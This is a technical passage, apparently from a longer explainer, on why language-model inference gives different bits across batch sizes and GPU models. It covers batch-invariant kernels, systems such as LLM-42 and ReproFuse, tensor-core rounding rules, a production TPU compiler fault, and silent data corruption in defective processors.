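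Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a GPU that has two cores and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum so that both cores have work, and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core can take whole sums, and the kernel adds the four numbers from left to right. Now let the numbers be 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and let the machine keep three significant digits:

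Alone: (100 + 0.4) + (0.4 + 0.4) = 100 + 0.8 = 101

In a batch of four: ((100 + 0.4) + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

In the first case, two of the 0.4s are added together before the large number, and their sum is big enough to change the rounded total. In the second, each 0.4 is too small to change the total.

Thinking Machines Lab showed the same effect in a real matrix multiplication. It multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, starting with that same row, by the same matrix. The results for the shared row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because each result is a sum of 4,096 products, up to a million in size, that nearly cancel out. Repeating either calculation on the same GPU and software reproduced its result every time.

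A few lines of code can create this dependence. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, reproduce part of a kernel that an AI system wrote. For long texts, the kernel divides 528 by eight times the batch size and rounds up to get the number of pieces to split each sum into, with a maximum of 64. It therefore splits each sum into 64 pieces for a request on its own, five in a batch of 16, and only one in a batch of 66 or more. Bao and colleagues examined 83 published AI-written kernels that could have this problem and confirmed it in 19. The usual tests for such kernels do not reveal it because they accept results within a tolerance.

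The effect does not mean that information leaks from one user's request to another's. In Cankaya's experiments, the words in the neighbouring requests never made a difference. Some changes in batch size, such as from four to five, occasionally made no difference either, and batch size stopped mattering when the server was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The lengths of the neighbouring requests can matter, however. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that one attention kernel changes its method according to the longest text in the batch.

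A server's operator could in principle reproduce every answer by sending the same requests in the same batches, but a user cannot, because the user does not control the other requests and usually cannot see them. According to Thinking Machines Lab, servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips instead of GPUs have the same problem.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on how many others the server processes with it. To make a whole model batch-invariant, Thinking Machines Lab had to change the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. The other operations work on each number separately, so they have no order of addition that could vary.

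Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the average of their squares. With a large batch, each core handles whole tokens. With a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so a fast kernel would split each sum between several cores. The simplest fix is never to split a sum. This leaves some cores idle, but small batches take little time anyway.

For matrix multiplication, a GPU divides the output into square tiles and gives each tile to a core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers in tiles of 128 by 128 makes only 64 tiles, too few to keep a large GPU busy, so standard software may also split the sums within each tile. For small batches, it may also switch to different hardware instructions, which can add numbers in a different order. Thinking Machines Lab used one tile size and one instruction for every batch size and did not split the sums. It reports a speed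 loss of about 20 percent compared with NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss on one matrix shape from Llama-3.1-8B, where the fixed kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, 63 percent below the standard kernel's 527 trillion.

In the attention operation, a model processes each new token by combining stored numbers, called keys and values, from all the tokens before it. The order of addition can depend on how the server divides up a single request, as well as on the size of the batch. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens and has 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones. Handling the two groups separately takes three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones, while handling all 128 together takes four blocks, which changes the order of the sums. Thinking Machines Lab solved this by storing the new keys and values before the attention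 kernel starts, so that the kernel always reads them in one continuous layout.

Long texts create a second difficulty. While a model is writing, it handles only one new token per request, so a kernel that never splits the sums would leave most of the GPU idle. Standard kernels therefore divide the text evenly into as many pieces as they need to keep the cores busy. With 1,000 stored tokens and four pieces, each piece has 250 tokens. Always using four pieces would not make the results consistent, because the boundaries would still move. If the server processed the 1,000th token as part of a longer stretch ending at token 1,200, each piece would have 300 tokens.

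The solution was to fix the size of the pieces and let their number vary. With a size of 256 tokens, a 1,000-token text is split into three full pieces and one of 232. The boundaries fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 regardless of load, and different cores can still work on different pieces.

With these kernels in place, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. Thinking Machines Lab measured how much the kernels slowed generation in a separate test. A server with one GPU running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens with vLLM's default settings, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

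### LLM-42: write quickly, then check

In January 2026, Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington described LLM-42, a system that instead keeps the fast kernels and corrects the few tokens that come out differently. It relies on most kernels adding numbers in the same order whenever the total batch size is the same.

The server first processes the prompt separately from other requests, which makes the first token repeatable. It then writes the next few dozen tokens in whatever batch is running and holds them back from the user. A second run of the model, called the verifier, then processes those tokens in a single pass of fixed size, with dummy tokens filling any empty places. The verifier can process all the tokens at once because they are already known, so it takes much less time per token than writing them did.

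If the verifier produces the same tokens, the server releases them along with one further token from the verifier. If the third token differs, for example, the server keeps the first two, uses the verifier's third token, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored keys and values with the verifier's, because the originals may contain small rounding differences even when every token matches. Each check yields at least one new token, so generation always advances.

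LLM-42 compares duplicate results on a single machine, but a mismatch does not indicate a fault, because both results are legitimate roundings of the same calculation. The server uses the verifier's result only because it is repeatable; it is no more accurate than the other.

Checking only a few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, but checking many wastes more work when an early token differs. In one test, the server recomputed 6.8 percent of tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46 percent when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

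The main advantage of LLM-42 is that requests can skip the check if they don't need repeatable answers. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, a server using SGLang, another popular serving program, produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them down, and the total fell to 415 tokens per second, compared with 911 with LLM-42.

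The approach is less attractive when every request needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight such tests, but Xin and colleagues report that a newer version of that mode is 1.76 times as fast as the one in LLM-42's code. Zhao and colleagues found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's deterministic mode when all requests needed checking. In their tests, it discarded 18 percent of tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45 percent with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and they suggest that a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it uses. Xin's and Zhao's groups were both promoting rival systems, though Xin and colleagues checked that their copy of LLM-42 performed about as well as the original.

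Chu and colleagues reduce the checking by running the verifier only when the two highest logits are close. With Llama-3.1-8B, they checked 19 percent of tokens, and every text in their tests still matched. With a model trained to reason at length, they checked about half. They set the threshold for each model by trial, so a change would go unnoticed at any step where the gap between the logits was too large to trigger a check.

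CoRun, the system from Zhao and colleagues, avoids a second pass by keeping the batch size constant. It processes prompts one at a time, then adds dummy requests to bring every batch up to, for example, 256 requests. This works well on a busy server, but when there are few real requests, most of the computation goes to the dummies, and CoRun can be slower than the batch-invariant kernels it is meant to replace.

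### Deterministic modes in serving software

Both vLLM and SGLang now have a deterministic mode, which is off by default and can be turned on with a single setting. vLLM's version is still in beta. Its documentation once listed only NVIDIA's H100, H200, B100 and B200 chips, but now also covers older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that the mode also works with random sampling, where using the same starting number, called the seed, gives the same random choices.

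Developers want these modes for debugging and for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. Typically, one program writes the answers and another recalculates the probability of each token to adjust the model. Training can fail if the two programs round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the model's scores collapsed partway through training, but not when the two programs gave bit-identical results or when the researchers added a statistical correction for the mismatch.

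Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of 34 percent for SGLang's deterministic mode, compared with 61.5 percent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The latter figure matches the increase from 26 to 42 seconds. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24 to 36 percent in SGLang's throughput, the number of tokens it processes per second. On larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that vLLM's mode could cut throughput by as much as 74 percent. On servers with four GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the time per token was 1.6 to 6.3 times the default with SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times with vLLM's, although some of the worst results came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

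Much of this overhead may be avoidable. Detent, the system from Xin and colleagues, keeps many of the fast kernels and holds constant only the few settings that let the batch affect which kernel is used. When tuned for the expected traffic, it took 4 to 17 percent longer per token than the default. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it wrote its own batch-invariant kernels, including two for attention that suit different loads but add numbers in the same order. It describes the overhead of batch invariance as negligible.

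The modes do not always produce identical bits. Qin and colleagues compared complete sets of logits while varying the batch, the size of the chunks in which the server processed a prompt, whether the server had generated a passage or received it in the prompt, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. They made 784 comparisons for each model and setting. In the table, FA3 and Triton are alternative attention kernels.

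| Software and mode | Llama-3.1-8B: identical | Gemma3-4B: identical |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 282 | 78 |
| vLLM, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 209 |
| vLLM, deterministic, Triton | 784 | 447 |
| SGLang, default | 269 | 130 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 784 | 291 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 402 | 338 |

Many of the failures are outside the scope of batch invariance. For example, SGLang's Triton kernels use different methods for reading and writing, and 381 of their 382 mismatches with Llama came from comparing the two. But with Gemma, changing the batch alone altered some logits in all four deterministic settings. vLLM's list of tested models does not include Gemma 3, so users who need repeatable answers have to check their model and kernel. The test is also stricter than comparing texts, since most differences in logits are too small to change a token.

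Qin and colleagues built a serving program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to show that its results do not depend on any of these four things, assuming the compiler and the GPU behave as specified. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, but it runs on only one GPU and is slower than the default modes of vLLM and SGLang. The proof covers repeatability, not correctness; as they point out, a server that always returned zeros would also be deterministic. Vosti, CoRun and Detent also do not guarantee the same bits on a different type of GPU.

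## Why different GPU models compute different results

Fixed kernels and batch sizes make one model of GPU repeat its own results, but the same program can still produce different bits on another model. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example, a sum of four products in 16-bit arithmetic:

65504 × 1 + 1 × 0.001 + (−65504) × 1 + 1 × 0.001

The exact answer is 0.002. In the reported test, an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.0020 and an NVIDIA L40S returned 0. As in the earlier sum of 65504, −65504 and 1, the large numbers cancel, so rounding determines the result.

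Different GPU models can compute different results because their matrix-multiplication circuits follow different rounding rules, and because software may choose a different kernel for each model.

### Rounding inside the matrix unit

GPUs do most of a language model's arithmetic in matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. NVIDIA calls them tensor cores. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) describes how they add up products. The unit multiplies each pair of numbers exactly, then finds the largest exponent among a group of products and the running total. It shifts the other numbers to match that exponent, as people line up decimal points before adding, and drops any digits beyond a fixed width. It then adds the group and cuts the sum down to the output format.

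IEEE 754, the standard for ordinary floating-point arithmetic, requires a separate rounding after every addition. This takes a lot of circuitry and AI models tolerate small errors, so NVIDIA left it out when it introduced matrix units with the V100 in 2017. No standard covered this kind of arithmetic at the time, and NVIDIA has changed the group size and the width in later generations. The table gives Khattak and Mikaitis's measurements for five of the 11 GPUs they studied. "Places" means the binary places kept after the leading digit of the largest number.

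| GPU | 16-bit inputs: products per group | 16-bit inputs: places | 8-bit inputs: products per group | 8-bit inputs: places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 4 | 23 | not supported | not supported |
| A100 | 8 | 24 | not supported | not supported |
| L40S | 8 | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 13 |
| B200 | 16 | 25 | 32 | 25 |

One extra place can change the result of the four-product sum. The largest product, 65504, lies between 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶. With 24 places, the smallest amount the unit can keep next to it is 2¹⁵ × 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻⁹, or about 0.00195, so the unit drops both 0.001s and returns 0. With 25 places, the smallest amount is about 0.00098, so the unit cuts each 0.001 down to that and returns 0.00195, or 0.0020 to four decimal places.

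These rules therefore predict 0.0020 on an H100 but 0 on both the A100 and the L40S, whose matrix units treat 16-bit numbers identically. Badash and colleagues also found that the A100 and L40S follow the same rules, but they do not explain why the A100 returned 0.0020 in their example. One possible reason is a difference in software.

The number of products a GPU adds at once can matter as much as the number of digits it keeps. Suppose the first two of 16 products are 1 and −1, the ninth is 2⁻²⁸, and the rest are zero. An A100 adds the first eight products and gets 0, then adds the second eight and returns the correct answer, 2⁻²⁸. The newer H100 keeps more digits, but it adds all 16 products at once, so it drops the 2⁻²⁸ when lining it up with the 1 and returns 0.

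The result can even depend on which two numbers produced a product. Both 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 × 2.25 equal 2.25, but when Khattak and Mikaitis had a V100 add two products of 2⁻²³ to each, it returned 2.25 + 2⁻²² for the first and 2.25 for the second. The V100 sets a product's exponent by adding the exponents of its two factors, and it doesn't normalise the product (shift it so that a single binary digit stands before the point) before summing. The exponent is 0 for 1.5 × 1.5 and 1 for 1 × 2.25, so the cut-off is one place higher in the second case and both small products are lost.

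A single chip can also have two sets of rules. One instruction on the H100 multiplies 8-bit numbers directly and keeps 13 places. Another first converts them to 16-bit numbers, splits the 32 products into two interleaved groups, and keeps 25 places.

### Finding the rules with test inputs

NVIDIA does not document this behaviour, so researchers work it out by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers. *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* used this method on the V100, T4 and A100. Badash and colleagues turned the method into a series of tests they could repeat on each new chip.

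To find the groups, Badash and colleagues chose a set of products and gave them values of about a million, half of them negative so that they cancelled. They made every other product about a millionth. They repeated the calculation with the chosen set at zero. If the unit adds the set separately, the large values cancel before the unit adds the tiny ones, and the two results match bit for bit. Otherwise, the tiny values are too small to fit within the unit's width alongside the large ones, and the results differ. They tried every possible set. On the A100's generation of chips, the only such group was the running total and the first eight products.

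To measure the width, they calculated 1 − 1 + x and halved x until the answer became zero. On the A100's generation, the smallest x that gave a nonzero answer was 2⁻²⁴. To test the rounding, they set x to three quarters of 2⁻²⁴. The chip returned 0, whereas rounding to the nearest value would have given 2⁻²⁴, which showed that the chip drops the extra digits.

These tests can find only behaviour that somebody thought to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis therefore built software models of the matrix units and compared them with real chips on as many as ten million random inputs, correcting the models whenever the results differed. This is how they discovered the V100's treatment of 2.25. Random tests cannot cover every input, since 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers have about 10⁷⁷ possible values. After a GitHub user reported a mismatch, they found another undocumented rule, which applies only to extremely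 small numbers.

*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models ten generations of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD, and *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) covers three generations from AMD.

Once the rules are known, an ordinary processor can reproduce a GPU's results bit for bit. Badash and colleagues' simulator matched real chips exactly in 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices. An auditor could use it to repeat a GPU's work without owning that GPU, but it is slow. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers took about 50 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro. At the 527 trillion operations per second Gond and colleagues measured, a GPU would need about a quarter of a millisecond. Badash and colleagues have not yet built the simulator into a complete model. Doing so would also require the exact details of operations such as attention.

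### Software that picks a different kernel for each chip

A matrix unit adds only a few products at a time, while a sum in a language model can have thousands. Software controls how these small sums combine into the full one. Cankaya explains that software can chain matrix instructions in many ways but can't change the order of addition inside one instruction.

How a sum is split often depends on the chip, partly because chips have different numbers of cores. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried a common rule that splits each sum into enough pieces to keep the whole chip busy. For the same matrix multiplication, the rule produced two pieces on an A100 with 108 cores, eight on an L40S with 142, and 16 on an H100 with 114.

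Other software, called an autotuner, times several kernel settings on the local chip and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran one on nine matrix multiplications, and it chose the same settings on all three chips for only three of them. When they repeated the search on a single A100, its choice changed for one of the nine because two settings were almost equally fast. But many of these settings affect only speed. With standard arithmetic and a fixed order for combining the pieces, seven of the nine results were still bit-identical across the chips. The number of pieces was the main setting that changed the bits.

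Cooper and colleagues also tested the effects of hardware and software separately. To test the hardware, they ran the same kernels on every chip's matrix units. The A100 and L40S agreed on all nine multiplications, and the H100 disagreed with both on all nine, as the rules in the table suggest. To test the software, they used standard 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds identically on all three chips, and let NVIDIA's library choose the kernels for seven multiplications. The A100 and L40S disagreed on all seven, the L40S and H100 on five, and the A100 and H100 on four.

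Software can therefore make the A100 and L40S disagree even though their matrix units follow the same rules. This may have happened with the four products. A kernel that added the first and third products separately from the second and fourth would get 0.002 on either chip.

### Twelve configurations and one set of problems

These rounding differences can change a language model's answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on maths and programming problems with greedy decoding. They repeated each test in 12 configurations, one for each combination of GPU model (L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They compared three number formats: BF16, which is common in AI work and has eight significant binary digits; FP16, the 16-bit format in the earlier examples, which has 11; and the 32-bit FP32, which has 24.

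Scores varied most when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, attempted 30 problems from a 2024 maths competition. In BF16, its score had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations, and the length of its answer to a given problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,190 tokens. The full range was wider than these figures, which Yuan and colleagues summarise as variation of up to 9 percent and 9,000 tokens. On A100s alone, the model solved between 11 and 16 problems, depending on the configuration.

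With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a few changed answers shift the score a lot. On a set of 500 maths problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was only 1.04 points, although the model wrote different text in at least two configurations for 99.6 percent of the problems.

The experiment does not show that the GPU model caused most of this variation, because changes in the batch size and the number of GPUs were enough to produce large swings. Across the six L40S configurations alone, the competition score had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, more than across all 12 configurations.

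Cooper and colleagues isolated the chip's effect better by using one GPU at a time and a batch size of 32. They tested three models on four sets of problems in BF16. At least two of the three GPUs (A100, L40S and H100) produced different texts for between 31 and 100 percent of problems, depending on the model and the set. Repeated runs on the same GPU also differed, but in at most about 25 percent of comparisons, because the server grouped the requests differently each time.

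More precise numbers make such changes much rarer. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, FP32 reduced the standard deviation of the score to zero on the competition problems and to 0.12 points on the 500 problems. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16, so they designed LayerCast, which stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts each set to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast solved 13 of the 30 competition problems in all six A100 configurations and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32. When the model picks tokens at random, averaging many answers also reduces the variation in the score. With 64 answers to each competition problem, the standard deviation in BF16 was 0.37 points across the same six configurations.

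Extra precision can't guarantee identical texts, because some choices between tokens are almost exactly tied. Cooper and colleagues examined the two highest logits at 2.6 million steps. The two logits were within 0.1 of each other at about 1 percent of steps, and within 0.001 at about one step in 10,000. Reducing the rounding errors tenfold therefore makes changed tokens about ten times rarer.

### ReproFuse: the same additions on every chip

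In September 2026, Cooper and colleagues released ReproFuse, which makes different chips carry out the same additions in the same order. It follows four rules:

- Use only a standard 32-bit instruction that calculates a × b + c and rounds once. It gives the same bits on every chip and runs on the GPU's ordinary cores instead of its matrix units.
- Never tune a kernel on the local chip. Only the shape of the matrices may determine its settings.
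- Let the length of a sum determine how many pieces to split it into, and add the partial sums in a fixed order without atomic additions.
- Use the same settings for every batch of up to 64 requests, which makes the kernels batch-invariant within that range.

The first rule is easy to break by accident. Cooper and colleagues wrote their kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPUs. They turned off matrix units for 32-bit numbers in PyTorch, the AI software they were using, but that setting did not affect Triton. Unless they also turned the units off for each operation in Triton, the kernels used them and the three chips' results never all matched.

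To test ReproFuse, Cooper and colleagues ran matrix multiplications of seven shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using the same inputs on each. All seven results were bit-identical across the three chips. With LayerCast, which leaves the choice of kernel to NVIDIA's library, none of the seven results matched across all three chips.

ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. LayerCast writes a 32-bit copy of the weights to memory and reads it back, whereas ReproFuse reads the 16-bit weights and widens them inside the processor. Avoiding the matrix units still slows computation. In a separate test, a typical matrix multiplication took 2.4 times as long without them when the model was generating text, and 5.6 times as long when it was processing a prompt.

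ReproFuse covers only the linear layers, where the model multiplies numbers by its weights. These layers account for most of the arithmetic, but attention, normalisation and the step that picks the next token still use kernels that can vary by chip. Cooper and colleagues compared complete answers for the same three models and four sets of problems. With ReproFuse, all answers matched across the three GPUs in 11 of the 12 combinations, compared with seven for LayerCast. In the remaining combination, the text differed for one problem because the H100's attention kernel produced a slightly different number in the model's first layer. The difference grew until it changed one token, but the final answer stayed the same.

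Two GPU models can produce the same text even when many of the underlying numbers differ slightly. With ReproFuse, the gap between the two highest logits was bit-identical on the A100 and L40S at 98.4 percent of steps, but the gap on the H100 was bit-identical to that on either chip at only 9.6 percent.

Another approach is to make the order of addition irrelevant. *CertiSum* (2026) describes exact accumulation, in which the machine keeps a running total wide enough to hold every digit and rounds only at the end. The exact sum is the same in any order, so the rounded result is too. *CertiSum* applies this to training AI models so that different hardware can produce bit-identical results.

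### A date that looked like a hardware fault

Cooper and colleagues also found a source of disagreement that had nothing to do with arithmetic. Llama-3.2's template, which turns a user's message into the full prompt, normally inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, runs that were supposed to be identical received different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6 percent of problems produced different texts on different GPUs, in cases where all the texts would otherwise have matched. This looked like a hardware effect, and it affected ReproFuse as well as the methods they compared it with. They held the date constant for all the results they reported. Anyone comparing two machines should therefore check the complete prompt that reaches the model, because identical user messages can produce different prompts.

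### Precision and compiler faults at Anthropic

Companies that serve one model on several kinds of chip have to tell harmless rounding differences from real faults. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims for the same quality on all of them. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent requests to the wrong servers and was unrelated to the chips or their arithmetic. The other two affected TPUs.

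On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A feature meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. English answers could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

Anthropic noticed the other, older TPU fault in December 2024 and added a workaround. Claude calculated the probabilities of possible next tokens in BF16, but the TPU's processor for this work is built for 32-bit numbers. To save time, Google's compiler converted some operations to 32 bits and left others in BF16. Two operations could then produce different results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes excluded from the selection.

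In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before and after the method, and on whether debugging tools were on.

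The engineers eventually reproduced the bug in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors. A second TPU running the same compiled program would probably have been a less useful check, because the compiler's mistake would have affected both TPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company reversed the change, switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens, and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision.

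Anthropic's usual tests had missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic then developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions of a model from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

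## Manufacturing variation and processors that miscalculate silently

Two GPUs of the same model have the same rounding rules and can run the same kernels, but they are never physically identical. Most differences affect only speed and power use. But a few chips have defects that make them return wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. A second machine can often expose these errors, because a non-defective chip of the same design doesn't make them.

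### How chips of one design differ

A modern processor contains billions of transistors, switches so small that a factory cannot make them all alike. They vary in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. A transistor with a lower threshold switches faster but leaks more current when it is off. Chips of the same design can therefore differ in how fast they can run and in how much power they use at the same speed.

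Manufacturers test the chips and sort them, a process called binning. They may sell the fastest at a higher clock speed, and sell a chip with a broken core as a cheaper model with that core switched off. They also leave a margin by setting the clock slower than the chip can handle and the voltage higher than it needs.

A processor works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, small storage cells capture the signals that have arrived from the circuits before them. At 3 gigahertz, the ticks are 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) apart. If the slowest signal takes 270 picoseconds on one chip and 300 on another, both signals arrive in time, the slower one with a margin of 33 picoseconds, and both chips store the same bit.

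The variation does affect how long programs take. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) measured GPUs at five large computing centres. Among GPUs of the same model, performance varied by 8 percent on average and by up to 22 percent, and some outliers were up to 1.5 times slower than the median. A leaky chip reaches its power or temperature limit sooner and lowers its clock speed, and differences in cooling between machines also affect speed. A slower clock does not change the bits of the result, so Cankaya's runs could match exactly across different cards of the same type.

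Circuits called physical unclonable functions are designed to expose manufacturing variation. In one type, each memory cell has two matched halves, one pulling towards 0 and the other towards 1. When the power comes on, tiny differences between the transistors determine whether the cell settles at 0 or 1, so every chip starts with its own pattern of bits. Another type sends two signals along paths of the same design and records which arrives first. The pattern can identify a chip or supply a secret key, because even the factory cannot deliberately make a second chip with the same pattern. Some cells are so evenly balanced that their value changes from one start to the next, so the system must correct these errors before using the pattern as a key.

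### How a core begins to miscalculate

A defect can use up the margin on one path and leave the rest of the chip working normally. If a poor connection adds 40 picoseconds to the 300-picosecond path, the signal arrives 7 picoseconds after the tick. The storage cell then captures the old bit instead of the new one, and the program continues running with a wrong number.

This happens only when a calculation uses that path, so an instruction can fail for some numbers and work for others. The delay causes no error if the old bit happens to equal the new one, so the result can also depend on what the core was doing just before.

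Low voltage makes transistors slower, heat often does too, and ageing gradually raises their threshold voltage. Chip designs include margins for ageing, but some weak chips pass the factory's tests and start failing within weeks or months, as *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) explains. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that such failures at Google usually come long before the end of a chip's expected life. In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022), Meta's engineers list temperature, age and variation in the circuits that carry data among the factors that bring out silent errors. An article from SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, adds that some faulty chips may differ from healthy ones only in their timing.

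Engineers at Alibaba and their academic partners studied 27 faulty processors closely and measured the effect of heat (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*). One processor failed a certain test only above 59°C, which is within its normal range. It idled at about 45°C, and several days of testing below 59°C produced no errors. On six of the 27, errors per minute grew exponentially with temperature.

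Heat also produced some confusing symptoms. One core miscalculated only when other cores were busy. Those cores did not share the faulty component, but they shared a cooling system, so their work warmed the faulty core. On another processor, a test failed only if a more demanding test had run just before it. Wang and colleagues built a tool that briefly reduces a processor's workload when the processor gets too hot. With the temperature below 59°C, programs that had triggered errors ran for hours without any, and the tool was active for less than a second per hour on average.

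### Core 59

Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* describes one such fault, which engineers traced to a single core while investigating missing files in a database. The system stored files compressed. Before decompressing a file, it calculated the file's size and skipped the file if the result was zero. The faulty core occasionally produced zero for a file that had contents, so the system never wrote that file to the output. The application that needed the file later reported lost data.

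The engineers first saw the problem in a job that ran on many machines and failed intermittently. They reduced the job to one machine, but the failures were still intermittent. The job used several threads, which an operating system can spread over many cores, so only part of the work would have reached a faulty core. When they ran the job on a single thread, it failed consistently for certain numbers on core 59.

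They then narrowed the fault down to the power function in the programming language Scala. On core 59, the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ always came out as 0, while 1.1⁵² gave the right answer. The faulty machine also made other mistakes:

| Calculation | Correct whole-number part | Result on the faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1⁵³ | 156 | 0 |
| 1.1⁵² | 142 | 142 |
| 1.1³ | 1 | 0 |
| 1.1¹⁰⁷ | 26,854 | 32,809 |
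| 1.1⁻³ | 0 | 1 |

A computer typically calculates such a power through a series of simpler operations. Changing the exponent from 53 to 52 changes the bits that pass through the circuits, which probably explains why one calculation triggered the defect and the other did not. A simple check for implausible values would catch an answer of zero for 1.1⁵³, but it could miss an answer of 32,809 for 1.1¹⁰⁷, which is only 22 percent too high.

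Meta's engineers turned the failing calculation into a test and ran it on other machines, and some of them failed it too. Defects in separate chips can therefore affect the same calculation.

### Defective chips and wrong results

Google's 2021 paper *Cores that don't count* reported similar faults and called the affected cores "mercurial" because their errors came and went. It found that a small change in a program could greatly change how reliably the program ran, since it might then use a faulty component more or less often. Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines, and Meta reported hundreds of affected processors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

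A more precise figure comes from Alibaba, where Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors over 32 months and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 could corrupt data silently. The rate ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 across chip designs, and newer designs were not consistently better. Mitra and colleagues later estimated Google's rate at about 10 per 10,000, ranging from 3.2 to 18.6 across 11 computing platforms. They consider these figures a lower bound because tests miss some defects.

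The commonly quoted rate of chips that miscalculate silently is 1 in 1,000. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) attributes this figure to reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba, although Alibaba measured a rate only about a third as high. *Veritas* does not give an independent estimate, because Meta kept its defect rates confidential and published only comparisons between processor models.

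All these figures count chips that can miscalculate, so they do not mean that one result in 1,000 is wrong. Healthy chips very rarely make errors, and a defective one may return millions of correct results between errors.

| Study | Chips that can corrupt data silently | Wrong results from a chip with a known defect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3.61 per 10,000 | From 0.01 to hundreds per minute, on tests that the chip fails |
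| Mitra and colleagues | About 10 per 10,000 | Median of 0.82 per 1,000 hours of checking, across many tests |

The error rates differ so much partly because the researchers measured different things. Wang and colleagues repeated tests that they already knew a given processor would fail. Just over half of these processor-test pairs produced errors more than once a minute. Mitra and colleagues ran a broad range of tests on defective processors and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one about every 51 days. They found a similar rate in defective AI chips during training.

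If ten of a data centre's 10,000 processors were defective and miscalculated at Google's median rate, the data centre would produce a wrong output about every five days. The errors would always come from the same ten chips, whereas radiation upsets can strike any computer. Removing those chips would end the problem, but the operator has to find them first. Even one defective chip can miscalculate often if its work triggers the defect. At Alibaba, a single processor caused a service to wrongly report invalid data 26 times in about four and a half hours.

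### Which faults stay silent

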